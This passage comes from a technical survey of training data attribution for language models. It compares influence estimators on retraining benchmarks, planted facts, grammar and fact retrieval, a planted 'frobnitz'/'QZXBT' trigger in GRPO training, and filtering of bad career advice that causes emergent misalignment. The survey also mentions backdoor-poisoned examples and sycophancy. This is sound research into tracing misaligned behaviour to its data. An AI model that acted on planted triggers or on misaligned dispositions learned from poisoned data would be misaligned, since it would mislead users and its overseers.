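The drop from 0.464 to 0.257 for EK-FAC has several possible causes. Vary and colleagues averaged the scores of ten models, averaged the retrained outputs over five seeds and trained in batches of 8. Quirke and colleagues trained in batches of 64 and used a single checkpoint, which is usual for EK-FAC. Seed noise explains only part of the drop, because with the noise that Vary and colleagues measured, their ensemble would still score about 0.41 against single retrained models. Most of the rest could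 come from the ensemble, but the batch size also differed, and the two teams may have removed different amounts of data.

### Why MAGIC scores so much higher

Unlike the other methods, MAGIC predicts how one particular training run would change, by differentiating through that run. The test then repeats the same run with some data missing. Bergson's trainer is deterministic and leaves out a passage by multiplying the passage's loss by zero, so the starting weights, the order of the data and the contents of every batch stay the same. The retrained models differ only because of the missing data.

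A method that predicts the average output over seeds can't match MAGIC's correlation of 0.983 on this test. Vary and colleagues measured seed noise at 0.39 times the signal for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. At that noise level, even a perfect prediction of the average would have a correlation of only 1/√1.39, or 0.85, with the outputs of single runs. The exact limit in Quirke and colleagues' test is probably different because the two experiments aren't identical, but 0.983 is high enough that MAGIC must be capturing how one specific run responds to its data.

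The starting checkpoint also matters. The run begins from pretrained GPT-2 weights, so training changes the model fairly little, which suits MAGIC because it needs training to be smooth. Even in fine-tuning, Quirke and colleagues found that one constant in the Adam optimiser had to be set with care, and they used 10⁻⁶. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and this constant, added inside the root, keeps the result from changing sharply when the average is near zero.

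Quirke and colleagues do not say what fraction of the data they left out when training their 400 models. This makes the score of 0.983 hard to generalise, because a derivative computed on the full data set should predict the effect of removing 1% of the data much better than the effect of removing half.

### How the fraction removed changes the score

A made-up training set shows why. Half of its examples come in near-identical pairs. One copy from a pair changes the measured output by 1, and the second adds nothing. Each example in the other half changes the output by 0.5, regardless of which other examples are in the set. In each half of the data, increases and decreases are equally common.

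MAGIC, applied to the full data, gives every paired example a score of zero, because its twin is still there. It scores the other examples correctly. A datamodel fitted on random halves gives each paired example a score of 0.5, up or down, because half the time its twin is missing. The correlations between the predicted and actual outputs, with the seed held fixed, depend on how much data the test removes:

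| Data removed | Scores from the full data | Scores fitted on random halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.89 |

When the test removes 1% of the data, only about one pair in 10,000 loses both copies, so ignoring the pairs does no harm. When it removes half, a quarter of the pairs lose both. The datamodel's scores, by contrast, are right on average for models trained on half the data but exaggerate the effect of deleting one copy from the full set. These numbers assume that half the data consists of pairs, which won't be true of real data sets, but exact derivatives should lose accuracy as the test removes more data whenever examples can substitute for each other.

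Removing less data also weakens the signal. If effects add up, the variance from the choice of subset is about 25 times smaller when 1% of the data is missing than when half is missing. If the noise from the seed stays the same, it then makes up almost all of the variance. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect prediction of the average output would then correlate at only about 0.23 with outputs averaged over five fresh seeds. This is probably a large part of why all the methods did badly when Bae and colleagues left out single examples.

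Tests of small removals therefore need a fixed seed, while tests on random halves can average over several seeds. MAGIC's 0.983 and EK-FAC's 0.464 come from different kinds of test, and the gap between them greatly overstates how much better MAGIC would predict the average result of new training runs.

### What an attribution ensemble adds

Vary and colleagues' noise measurements make it possible to estimate that advantage. Even scores that predict perfectly how one run responds to losing data contain the luck of that run, which averaging over several runs reduces. For random halves, the highest possible correlations with the average output are:

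| Runs in the ensemble | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | WikiText-2, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Even exact attribution from a single training run poorly predicts what a CIFAR-10 classifier will do when retrained from random weights. For fine-tuned GPT-2, one run is nearly enough, and using more than ten adds little. Fine-tuning a chatbot on bad advice may be more like the GPT-2 case because it also starts from pretrained weights, but a misalignment rate may well depend more on chance than the loss on a Wikipedia article does.

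Real estimators also make errors that every model in the ensemble shares, which averaging can't remove. EK-FAC with ten models scored 0.464 on WikiText-2, far below the limit of 0.98, so most of its error there doesn't come from randomness in individual models. If the ensemble accounted for the whole difference between Quirke and colleagues' 0.257 and the seed-adjusted 0.41, using ten models would improve the score by about 60%. This estimate is rough because the batch sizes, and possibly the amounts of data removed, also differed.

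### Language model pretraining

Pretraining is a harder setting because the model sees billions of tokens and most passages hardly affect any given output. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on Nanochat models, small language models with a published training recipe. The models came in four sizes, from 286 million weights trained on 2.7 billion tokens to 1.38 billion weights trained on 18.2 billion tokens. The targets came from 256 subsets, each with 30% of the data, and the score is an average over 500 queries.

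Their own method, STRIDE, doesn't use gradients with respect to the model's weights. It freezes the trained model and learns 1,000 small corrections, called steering operators, each of which stands for one subset of the training data. If h is the model's internal activation at a late layer and o contains the numbers from which the model calculates the next token's probabilities, operator k changes o to

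o + B(h) aₖ

where B is a small network that all the operators share and aₖ is specific to subset k. Training rewards each operator for improving the model's predictions on its own subset, for leaving predictions on other data alone, and for having effects that add up across subsets.

For a new query, STRIDE applies each operator in turn and records how much it lowers the loss. This gives a list y of 1,000 numbers. Each training passage belongs to ten of the subsets, and a matrix M records which ones. If effects add up, y is approximately Mw, where w contains one score per passage. The largest setting has about 11.4 million passages, so there are far more unknown scores than equations. STRIDE resolves this by assuming that few passages matter to any one query, and minimises

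½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

where the second term pushes most of the scores to exactly zero. The mathematics of sparse recovery says that the number of measurements needed grows with k log(n/k), where k is the number of passages that matter and n is the total. With 50 influential passages this comes to about 617, which is below 1,000, although the theory leaves out a constant factor.

The operators never learn from a model retrained on a subset. They learn to improve predictions on the subset's text, which might or might not resemble what retraining would do, so the comparison with retrained models is a real test of the idea:

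| Method | 286M weights | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep, text embeddings trained for attribution | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible |
| LoGRA, compressed gradients | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| GTE, general-purpose text embeddings | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| TF-IDF, word overlap | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |

STRIDE scores best at every size, but it explains only about 3% of the rank variance. LoGRA, the only gradient method that Dagli and colleagues ran on these models, explains less than 2%. Word overlap, which uses no information about the model, does almost as well as LoGRA, and GTE does better than LoGRA on the largest model. LoGRA compresses the gradients heavily and uses a single checkpoint, so SOURCE or an EK-FAC ensemble could still score better.

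Scores also vary a lot between queries. For STRIDE on the largest model, the standard deviation was 0.131, so if the scores are roughly normal, about one query in ten had a correlation of zero or below. Some of that spread is sampling error from having only 256 subsets, and noise from the seeds probably lowers all the scores in the table. Small differences in score are also weak evidence that one method is more useful than another. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that because retraining targets are noisy, closer agreement with them does not guarantee that a method is better at finding the relevant documents.

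The results for the largest model need particular caution. Dagli and colleagues give LoGRA a score at that size, but they also write that it could not run to completion. Training 256 target models on 30% of the data each would take as many tokens as 77 full pretraining runs, or about 1.4 trillion, which would take roughly a year on the single H100 graphics processor they describe using.

Their fine-tuning results are less consistent. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on four sets of instructions and conversations:

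| Method | Alpaca | Tulu | FLAN | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.243 | 0.161 | 0.193 | 0.400 |
| AirRep | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.461 |
| LESS, compressed gradients adjusted for Adam | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.256 |
| TracIn, final checkpoint only | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.148 | 0.106 |
| LoGRA | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.248 |

The higher scores on SafeRLHF, a set of conversations about harmful requests, are the least reliable because they come from only five retraining subsets, compared with 100 for each of the other three datasets. Averaging over 500 queries doesn't fix this. All the queries share the same five subsets, so one unusual retrained model would affect every query's ranking.

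The largest model in any of these pretraining tests has 1.38 billion weights. Companies with the strongest current models generally don't publish their sizes, but DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights, nearly 500 times as many, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 800 times as many. STRIDE's score hardly changed as the models grew fivefold, which is mildly encouraging, but DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than any model tested.

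### When no set of scores can work

Every method so far predicts the effect of a group of training examples by adding up their individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* addresses cases where adding fails no matter how good the scores are.

Suppose groups A and B both teach one fact, groups C and D both teach another, and a question requires both facts. A model trained on any two of the four groups answers correctly only if it has one group from each side:

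| Groups in the training set | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Group A appears in three of the pairs, and the model succeeds on two of them. It also succeeds on two of the three pairs without A. The same is true of B, C and D, so a linear datamodel gives all four groups the same score and predicts 2/3 for every pair.

Other scores don't help, because the sums for AC and BD always add up to the total of all four scores, as do the sums for AD and BC and for AB and CD. If a method ranks one pair near the top, it has to rank the complementary pair equally near the bottom. The average rank of the successful pairs therefore equals the average rank of the failures, and the rank correlation is exactly zero, regardless of the amount of retraining or averaging.

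A short formula does describe the results. With a = 1 if group A is in the training set and 0 otherwise, and the same for the other groups, the output is

(a + b − ab)(c + d − cd)

Multiplied out, it contains terms with two, three and all four groups, so a datamodel with an extra term for each pair of groups would also be incomplete when applied to training sets of every size. But the formula is compact because it is a product of simple factors. Tensor network datamodels are built on this property. One version predicts the output as a sum of R products,

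Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼ zⱼ)

where zⱼ records whether group j is present, and α and β are numbers fitted to the results of real retraining. For 24 groups and four products, this takes 192 numbers, while a full table of outcomes would have 16.8 million entries.

The main experiment used 24 groups and trained a new transformer from scratch for each subset. Each question required applying three number relations in a row, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Several groups taught the same relation, so groups could be interchangeable or could depend on each other. The table gives the normalised squared error on new subsets. Lower is better, and by the usual convention, always predicting the average scores 1. The last column shows the error in predicting the result of removing every group that teaches one of the relations.

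| Datamodel | Error with 512 training runs | Error with 1,024 training runs | Error for joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With a term for each pair | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Kernel (radial basis function) | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, chain | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of runs hardly improved the linear model, which still left about two thirds of the variance unexplained. The small gain suggests that its errors come from its additive form and not from a lack of data. Both tensor networks did better with 512 runs than any other model did with 1,024. The chain version had half the linear model's error on joint removal, which is closest to what a developer does when deleting all the data on a topic.

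This task was designed to contain strong interactions, and the gains were smaller in more ordinary fine-tuning. On a task where Qwen2-7B learned associations between sports and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in held-out subsets, a single tensor network 67%, and an ensemble of them 73%. These figures varied by 5 to 8 percentage points between splits of the data, so the single network's gain is modest. On AG News, a news topic classification dataset, the chain version estimated the importance of each group slightly better than the linear model at 128 training runs, while the sum-of-products version beat the linear model on only one of two measures of importance. Across all budgets, the results favoured the kernel model and simpler models with interaction terms.

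Data that gives a model a disposition could behave like either kind of task. The 5,900 pieces of bad career advice teach much the same lesson, so many of them can probably substitute for each other, as A and B do. A tensor network could represent that, but it needs hundreds of training runs for a couple of dozen groups, and someone has to choose the groups first.

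## Tests where the responsible data is known in advance

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) doesn't measure whether attribution scores can pick out the particular examples behind a behaviour. Testing this requires a behaviour whose source in the training data is already known. A researcher can plant the source, for example by adding documents about an invented fact, or search existing data for every passage with a property the behaviour should depend on.

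Finding the passages isn't enough, because the model may not have learned the behaviour from them. It may know that Warsaw is in Poland because a sentence said so, or it may guess from the Polish names that tend to appear near the word Warsaw. Retraining without the passages separates these cases. The complete test has four steps:

1. Split the training data into the passages with the property and everything else.
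2. Train one model on all the data and another, the filtered model, on everything else.
3. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Score the training data for these queries and count how many of the top-ranked passages have the property.

This test takes two training runs per property, compared with 500 for a standard LDS, but gives less information because the result doesn't depend on the sizes of the scores or on how the method ranks the passages with the property against one another.

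Researchers have the most control when they plant the responsible data themselves. The benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* teaches models fictitious facts, some of them tied to new tokens added to the vocabulary, so a model can learn each fact only from the documents that contain it. Redundancy and distractors in the training data both made attribution worse. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses backdoor attacks to plant poisoned examples in the training data and reports that its method retrieves those examples.

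### Grammar and facts in small language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) applied the four steps to language model pretraining. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English text. The models had 125 million weights for the smaller data sets and 356 million for the largest. They also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

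They chose four grammatical phenomena and tested each with pairs of sentences, one correct and one wrong. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. One of the four, negative polarity items, covers words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question. They also tested facts, such as which country a city is in, by having the model rank the right answer against other candidates. They tested only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences, and counted a fact as learned only if the right answer came first under three phrasings. To filter out a fact, they removed every sentence that contained both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared 30,000 times or more.

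The table gives the results for the 5.6-billion-token models and the Wikipedia model. Guessing would get half of the grammar pairs right and almost none of the facts.

| Property (example) | Queries | Full model right | Filtered model right | Right only in full model | Right only in filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself") | 1,000 | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
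| Negative polarity items ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore") | 100 | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars") | 1,000 | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Wh-islands ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?") | 1,000 | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Facts, main corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

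Step 3 treats every query in the "right only in full model" column as depending on the removed data, but the last column suggests that some do not. The full and filtered models started from the same weights but saw their data in different orders, so some answers would have changed even without the removal. If such chance changes were equally common in both directions, they would account for about 103 of the 354 reflexive pairs and about 60% of the facts. This is only a rough estimate, since removing data can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In an example from Sindlinger and colleagues, Warsaw stops competing with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once the sentences about Warsaw are gone. A second full model trained on reshuffled data would have shown how many answers change by chance, but they used a single seed.

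For the smallest model, removing the reflexive sentences actually raised accuracy on reflexives, from 58.1% to 61.7%.

### What the estimators found

The researchers compared three estimators, all computed from compressed gradients at the end of training. GradSim is plain gradient similarity, and K-FAC is the predecessor of EK-FAC. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the third, TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients and uses it to reduce the weight of directions that all the queries share. The researchers normalised every gradient to length 1 so that passages with large gradients wouldn't dominate the ranking. Their baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that uses no information about the model and ranks text by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words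 more weight.

They ranked training sentences by their score for the correct sentence in a pair minus their score for the wrong one. Suppose a training sentence about boys playing football scores 0.30 for "The boy hurt himself" and 0.29 for "The boy hurt herself", while a sentence about a king who blamed himself scores 0.22 and 0.10. The football sentence has the higher score for the correct sentence, but the king sentence ranks first by difference, 0.12 to 0.01, because subtraction cancels what the two test sentences have in common.

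For the 5.6-billion-token model, the table shows the share of the ten top-ranked training sentences that had the target property, averaged over the queries kept in step 3.

| Property | Queries | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexives | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

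For facts, the best result was 35% on the main corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. These rates are low, but a random pick would be right well under 1% of the time. The researchers removed about 891,000 sentences to cover the 113 facts that the main model had learned, or roughly 8,000 per fact, and each ranking included 5 million other sentences.

BM25 found reflexive sentences 100% of the time. The two test sentences differ only in the reflexive, so ranking by the difference amounts to searching for the word "himself". BM25 matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse than the best estimator on everything else. K-FAC also seems to rely heavily on matching words, since when it retrieved a reflexive sentence, the reflexive was the same word as in the query 96% of the time.

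High retrieval rates also don't always mean that the model depends on the retrieved data. K-FAC retrieved reflexive sentences more reliably for models trained on less text, even though removing those sentences from the two smallest training sets changed accuracy by only +3.6 and −2.7 percentage points. For reflexives and wh-islands, K-FAC's hit rate was only slightly higher on pairs that the full model had learned from the target sentences than on other pairs. K-FAC therefore seems to find similar text more than the text that caused the model's behavior.

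Some of the apparent misses come from imperfect labels. The researchers checked 100 candidate sentences by hand for two of the phenomena. Their wh-island filter found only 62% of the real cases, and 38% of the sentences it flagged were not wh-islands. An estimator that retrieved a real case the filter missed would have been marked wrong. The filter for quantifiers after "there" found 78% of the real cases, but the ones it missed stayed in the training data and probably explain why the model trained on the filtered data still got 91.3% right.

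A developer debugging a model often has only the answer it gave, with no matching wrong version whose score could be subtracted. Ranking by the correct sentence's score alone worked about as well as subtracting the wrong sentence's score for facts, wh-islands and quantifiers, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. The difference is a little easier to obtain for harmful advice, because the researcher could write a harmless answer to the same question, but two answers written separately would also differ in many other ways.

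### Related text that lacks the property

Many of the sentences counted as misses were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", K-FAC might retrieve a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee", which links "boy" to a masculine pronoun but contains no reflexive. For negative polarity items, it retrieved sentences that contained only a negation. Among the top ten sentences for Wikipedia facts, 66% contained just one of the two names and 19% contained both. About 22% had no main verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." (the categories overlap). Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to the normalisation. In a very short text, one mention of a city makes up most of the gradient, and scaling every gradient to length 1 gives that mention as much weight as a whole sentence.

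It is hard to tell whether these retrievals are mistakes. The model may need both kinds of sentence to get "himself" right, in which case the estimator was correct to rank the knee sentence highly and it should not have been counted as a miss. The scoring is especially strict for facts, because it counts top-ranked single-name sentences as misses even though the researchers removed many such sentences from the filtered model's data. Training a third model without the related sentences would show whether they matter.

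The filtered models suggest that models learn facts partly from text that doesn't state them. They still gave the right answer for 61 of the 113 facts that the main model had learned, even though every sentence containing both names had been removed from their training data. On Wikipedia, they did so for 398 of 659. But the filtered models could have gotten those answers from frequent names, which stayed in the data, or by guessing the most common answer for that kind of question.

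### Text that states a fact and text that moves the answer

Chang and colleagues studied the same problem in larger models. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their queries were 5,415 unfinished statements, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", each paired with the right answer.

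TrackStar calculates the gradient of the loss on each passage and divides each entry by the typical size of that entry during training, which the optimiser has already recorded. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random matrix P. With V for the optimiser's record of squared gradients, the compressed gradient of a passage z is

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

and the score is the cosine of the angle between G(z) and G(query). R plays the part of the curvature. It mixes an estimate from the training gradients with one from the query gradients, and so gives less weight to directions shared by all the queries, such as those that come from the phrase "is located in the following country". Storing the compressed gradients for all of C4 took 87 terabytes.

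The researchers then measured whether the top-ranked passages stated the fact, as judged by a separate language model that was wrong on 11 to 13% of the passages they checked by hand. They also used a tail-patch test to measure whether the passages changed the answer of the model being studied. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, with the original training settings, and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each query. The additional training step in *LoRIF* described at the start is a test of this kind.

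| Method | Queries with a passage stating the fact in the top ten | Average gain in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, text embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had about two and a half times as much effect on the model's answer. The researchers got a similar result when they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with the sentences stating each fact already marked. One more training step on a marked sentence raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 points for the sentences TrackStar ranked highest.

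Some of the most influential passages were easy to connect to the prompt, while others had no visible connection. For the prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was a biography of a different man called Alemayehu. For the prompt about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, it was a passage that gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. But for "Cadillac was formed in the city of", it was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics.

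The gradient dot product scores so badly because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients. Normalising the gradients fixes most of this. The size of the search also matters a lot. TRAK had done well in an earlier test that mixed each true sentence with 300 others, and Chang and colleagues reproduced that result, but TRAK almost never found the right sentence among all 19.6 million. A method that ranks the true sentence above 99.99% of irrelevant ones will nearly always put it first out of 300, but would put it around 2,000th out of 19.6 million. Recovery rates from small searches are therefore weak evidence of how well a method works at pretraining scale.

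### What a tail-patch test measures

The tail-patch test trains a finished model further on a passage, whereas retraining leaves the passage out from the start. Chang and colleagues chose the tail-patch test because repeated pretraining would take far too much compute.

Measuring the effect of one more training step also favours gradient methods, because that effect is roughly a dot product of gradients, as in TracIn, and gradient methods rank passages by some version of the same quantity. So when TrackStar beats BM25 on this test, the result mainly shows that the gradient approximation holds for a single step. The averaged influence scores that Nguyen and colleagues tested likewise tracked the effect of one extra step but not of leave-one-out retraining.

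Tail-patching, which takes one more training step on the passages, can disagree most with retraining without them about things the model learned early. If the model already knows a fact well, the passages that taught it have small gradients and one more step on them changes little, though the model might never have learned the fact without them. Chang and colleagues suspect something like this for the most common facts, where TrackStar found fewer passages stating the answer. Tail-patch gains were also about twice as large for questions the model got wrong as for those it got right (1.42 against 0.69 points for TrackStar on the Wikipedia sentences), because the probability of the right answer had more room to rise.

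As the models grew and saw more text, TrackStar found more of the passages that state the facts. If the trend continues, the gap between text that states a fact and text that influences the model's answer should shrink, but it was still large at 8 billion parameters.

Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, searched 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data for documents that influenced the answers of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the influential documents were mostly different for each question. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type, often by showing the steps of a method in formulas or code. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents that supported a factual answer ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of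 cases. A general tendency may be more like the mathematical problems than the facts, with many documents each contributing a little to many answers. However, neither Ruis and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues isolated the data for a behaviour and retrained without it.

### A planted trigger in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because the model generates its own training data. In one version, GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. A reward function scores them, and training makes those that scored above their group's average more likely. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution methods can find the rollouts that led a model to learn a behaviour. Nautiyal, an independent researcher, used one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and released the tests as a toolkit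 called BehaviorTrace.

The planted behaviour was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT". GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives, so Nautiyal first trained the model on ten examples of the pairing. During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts earned a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The rollouts that earned the bonus are the known cause of the behaviour. At the end of each run, Nautiyal measured how many of 20 new "frobnitz" prompts produced "QZXBT".

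Retraining confirmed that the boosted rollouts mattered. Removing them lowered the share of "QZXBT" answers by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts did not change the share on any seed. With 20 prompts, those drops are seven, three and six answers, and the three-answer drop is weak evidence by itself. These runs used an earlier setup in which the bonus lasted throughout training, before Nautiyal had added checks for faulty runs. They don't show how much the behaviour depends on bonuses given only in the first 200 steps, followed by 800 steps without them. In the main setup, the final share of "QZXBT" answers was 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70 on three seeds with identical settings, a range wider than the largest drop from removing the boosted rollouts.

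Nautiyal then ranked all the rollouts with several estimators and selected as many from the top of each ranking as there were boosted rollouts. The table shows the share of the selected rollouts that had earned the bonus.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine with the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
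| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |

The three estimators scored more than four times chance, but that isn't enough to show that they succeeded. Ranking by gradient size (the fourth row) uses no information about "QZXBT", yet it beat all three on two seeds.

In GRPO, a group of answers that all get the same reward contributes nothing to the gradient, because none is above average. The bonus creates differences within groups, so steps with boosted rollouts tend to have large gradients. A method that finds the steps where the model learned anything will therefore find most of the steps with boosted rollouts. It can't do better than that with these data, because Nautiyal saved only one gradient per training step, shared by all the rollouts in it. Among the early steps with a nonzero gradient, every method, including random choice, scored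 within about 0.03 of chance.

### Fluency and unstable results

To distinguish rollouts within a step, Nautiyal calculated a gradient for each one. The logs didn't contain the text of the original rollouts, so he generated new ones from a checkpoint saved at step 100. He compared rollouts for the same prompt and measured how often a method ranked a rollout containing "QZXBT" above one without it. Chance would give 0.5.

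By then 82 to 93% of the rollouts contained "QZXBT", so a rollout without it was unusual and the model gave it a low probability. This makes fluency, the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, a good way to spot the behaviour with no attribution at all. On seed 2, fluency scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and the best estimator that used the direction of the gradient 0.669. After Nautiyal adjusted for fluency, the results were:

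| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Direction and size each work on two of the three seeds and fail on the other. Running only seed 0 would suggest that direction is useless, and running only seed 1 would suggest that direction works and size doesn't. Nautiyal decided before the experiment that direction would succeed only if it clearly beat both chance and size, and it did so on no seed. Generating a new batch of rollouts from the seed 1 checkpoint also lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, close enough to chance to reverse the conclusion. The usual confidence intervals don't account for this variation because they describe only one batch of rollouts from one model.

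The gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens alone gave a more stable result. Nautiyal compared them with a target gradient calculated from places where the model had written the word, and the average cosine was positive on all three seeds (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30). When he instead built the target by attaching "QZXBT" to the start of an answer, the cosine was close to zero on two seeds and negative on the third. The signal probably gets lost in a whole rollout because the word is only a few of its tokens. The evidence is promising but limited, because the test measures whether two gradients point the same way, not whether the method finds the responsible rollouts.

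A test like this can easily go wrong. An earlier version of the code saved only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which covered the weights for about 43 tokens of the vocabulary and left out those for the trigger, so nothing calculated from those gradients could have detected the behaviour. Nothing in the output would have revealed the error.

In this experiment, a text search for "QZXBT" and the reward records together find nearly all the boosted rollouts. Attribution would be worth its compute for behaviours with no such marker, such as emergent misalignment, where a researcher can't just score the few tokens in which the behaviour occurs. Nautiyal also cites work on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in which the behaviour came from so much of the training data that filtering out that data would have meant discarding a large part of the set. He deliberately planted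 a concentrated cause because a test needs one that a method could find.

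## Tests that filter training data by score and retrain to change a disposition

Most dispositions have no deliberately planted cause to check attribution scores against, so researchers usually test the scores by filtering the data and retraining. They rank the training examples by score, remove those at the top or bottom, retrain, and measure how often the new model shows the behaviour. Emergent misalignment suits this test well because one short fine-tuning run on a few thousand examples produces it, so researchers can repeat the run many times.

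### Turning a tendency into a measured output

A judge's verdict on one answer has no gradient, but the average verdict over many sampled answers does, because a small change in the weights changes the probability of each answer. If s(y) is the judge's score for answer y and p(y) is the probability that the model gives that answer, the gradient of the average score is

∇E[s] = E[s(y) ∇log p(y)]

where E stands for the average over answers sampled from the model. A researcher can therefore sample some answers, have a judge score them, and average the gradients of their log-probabilities, weighting each by its score. Reinforcement learning for language models relies on the same identity.

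For each of the 44 questions, Paulo and colleagues subtracted the average score of the misaligned model's ten answers from each answer's score. If four answers to one question score 8, 7, 1 and 0, where low means misaligned, their average is 4. With the sign reversed so that positive means misaligned, the weights are −4, −3, 3 and 4. These add up to zero, so anything that makes all four answers more likely by the same amount, such as writing in English, cancels out. This leaves whatever distinguishes the bad answers from the good ones.

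Paulo and colleagues built the query from the same questions they later used to measure misalignment, which could make the scores look better than they are. When they built it from only 22 of the 44 questions and still measured on all 44, the results hardly changed. Queries about the model's worldview also predicted effects on questions about safety emergencies, and vice versa. This is decent evidence that the scores track a general tendency rather than the details of particular questions.

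Instead of using a judge, researchers can measure a trait from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from text. They have found directions in the space of activations that are associated with traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, and a persona vector is one such direction. To compute it, they subtract the average activations on answers that don't show the trait from the average on answers that do. How far the activations extend along this direction changes smoothly with the model's weights, so it can serve as the measured output.

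### Filtering the bad career advice

Paulo and colleagues scored the 5,900 examples with EK-FAC influence functions and with the cosine similarity between gradients, and the two methods gave similar results. They then removed a fifth of the data in various ways and retrained 12 times for each way.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
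| Highest influence scores | about 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Sampling answers adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points after averaging over 12 models. This is far less than the differences between the influence rows, although differences between training runs also add noise. The removed groups were also the same size, so the ranking must carry some information about the examples' effects.

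Removing the lowest-ranked examples changed the rate twice as much as removing the highest-ranked ones, and in the opposite direction. This is odd because every example in the data set is bad. If each one raised the rate, removing any fifth of them would lower it.

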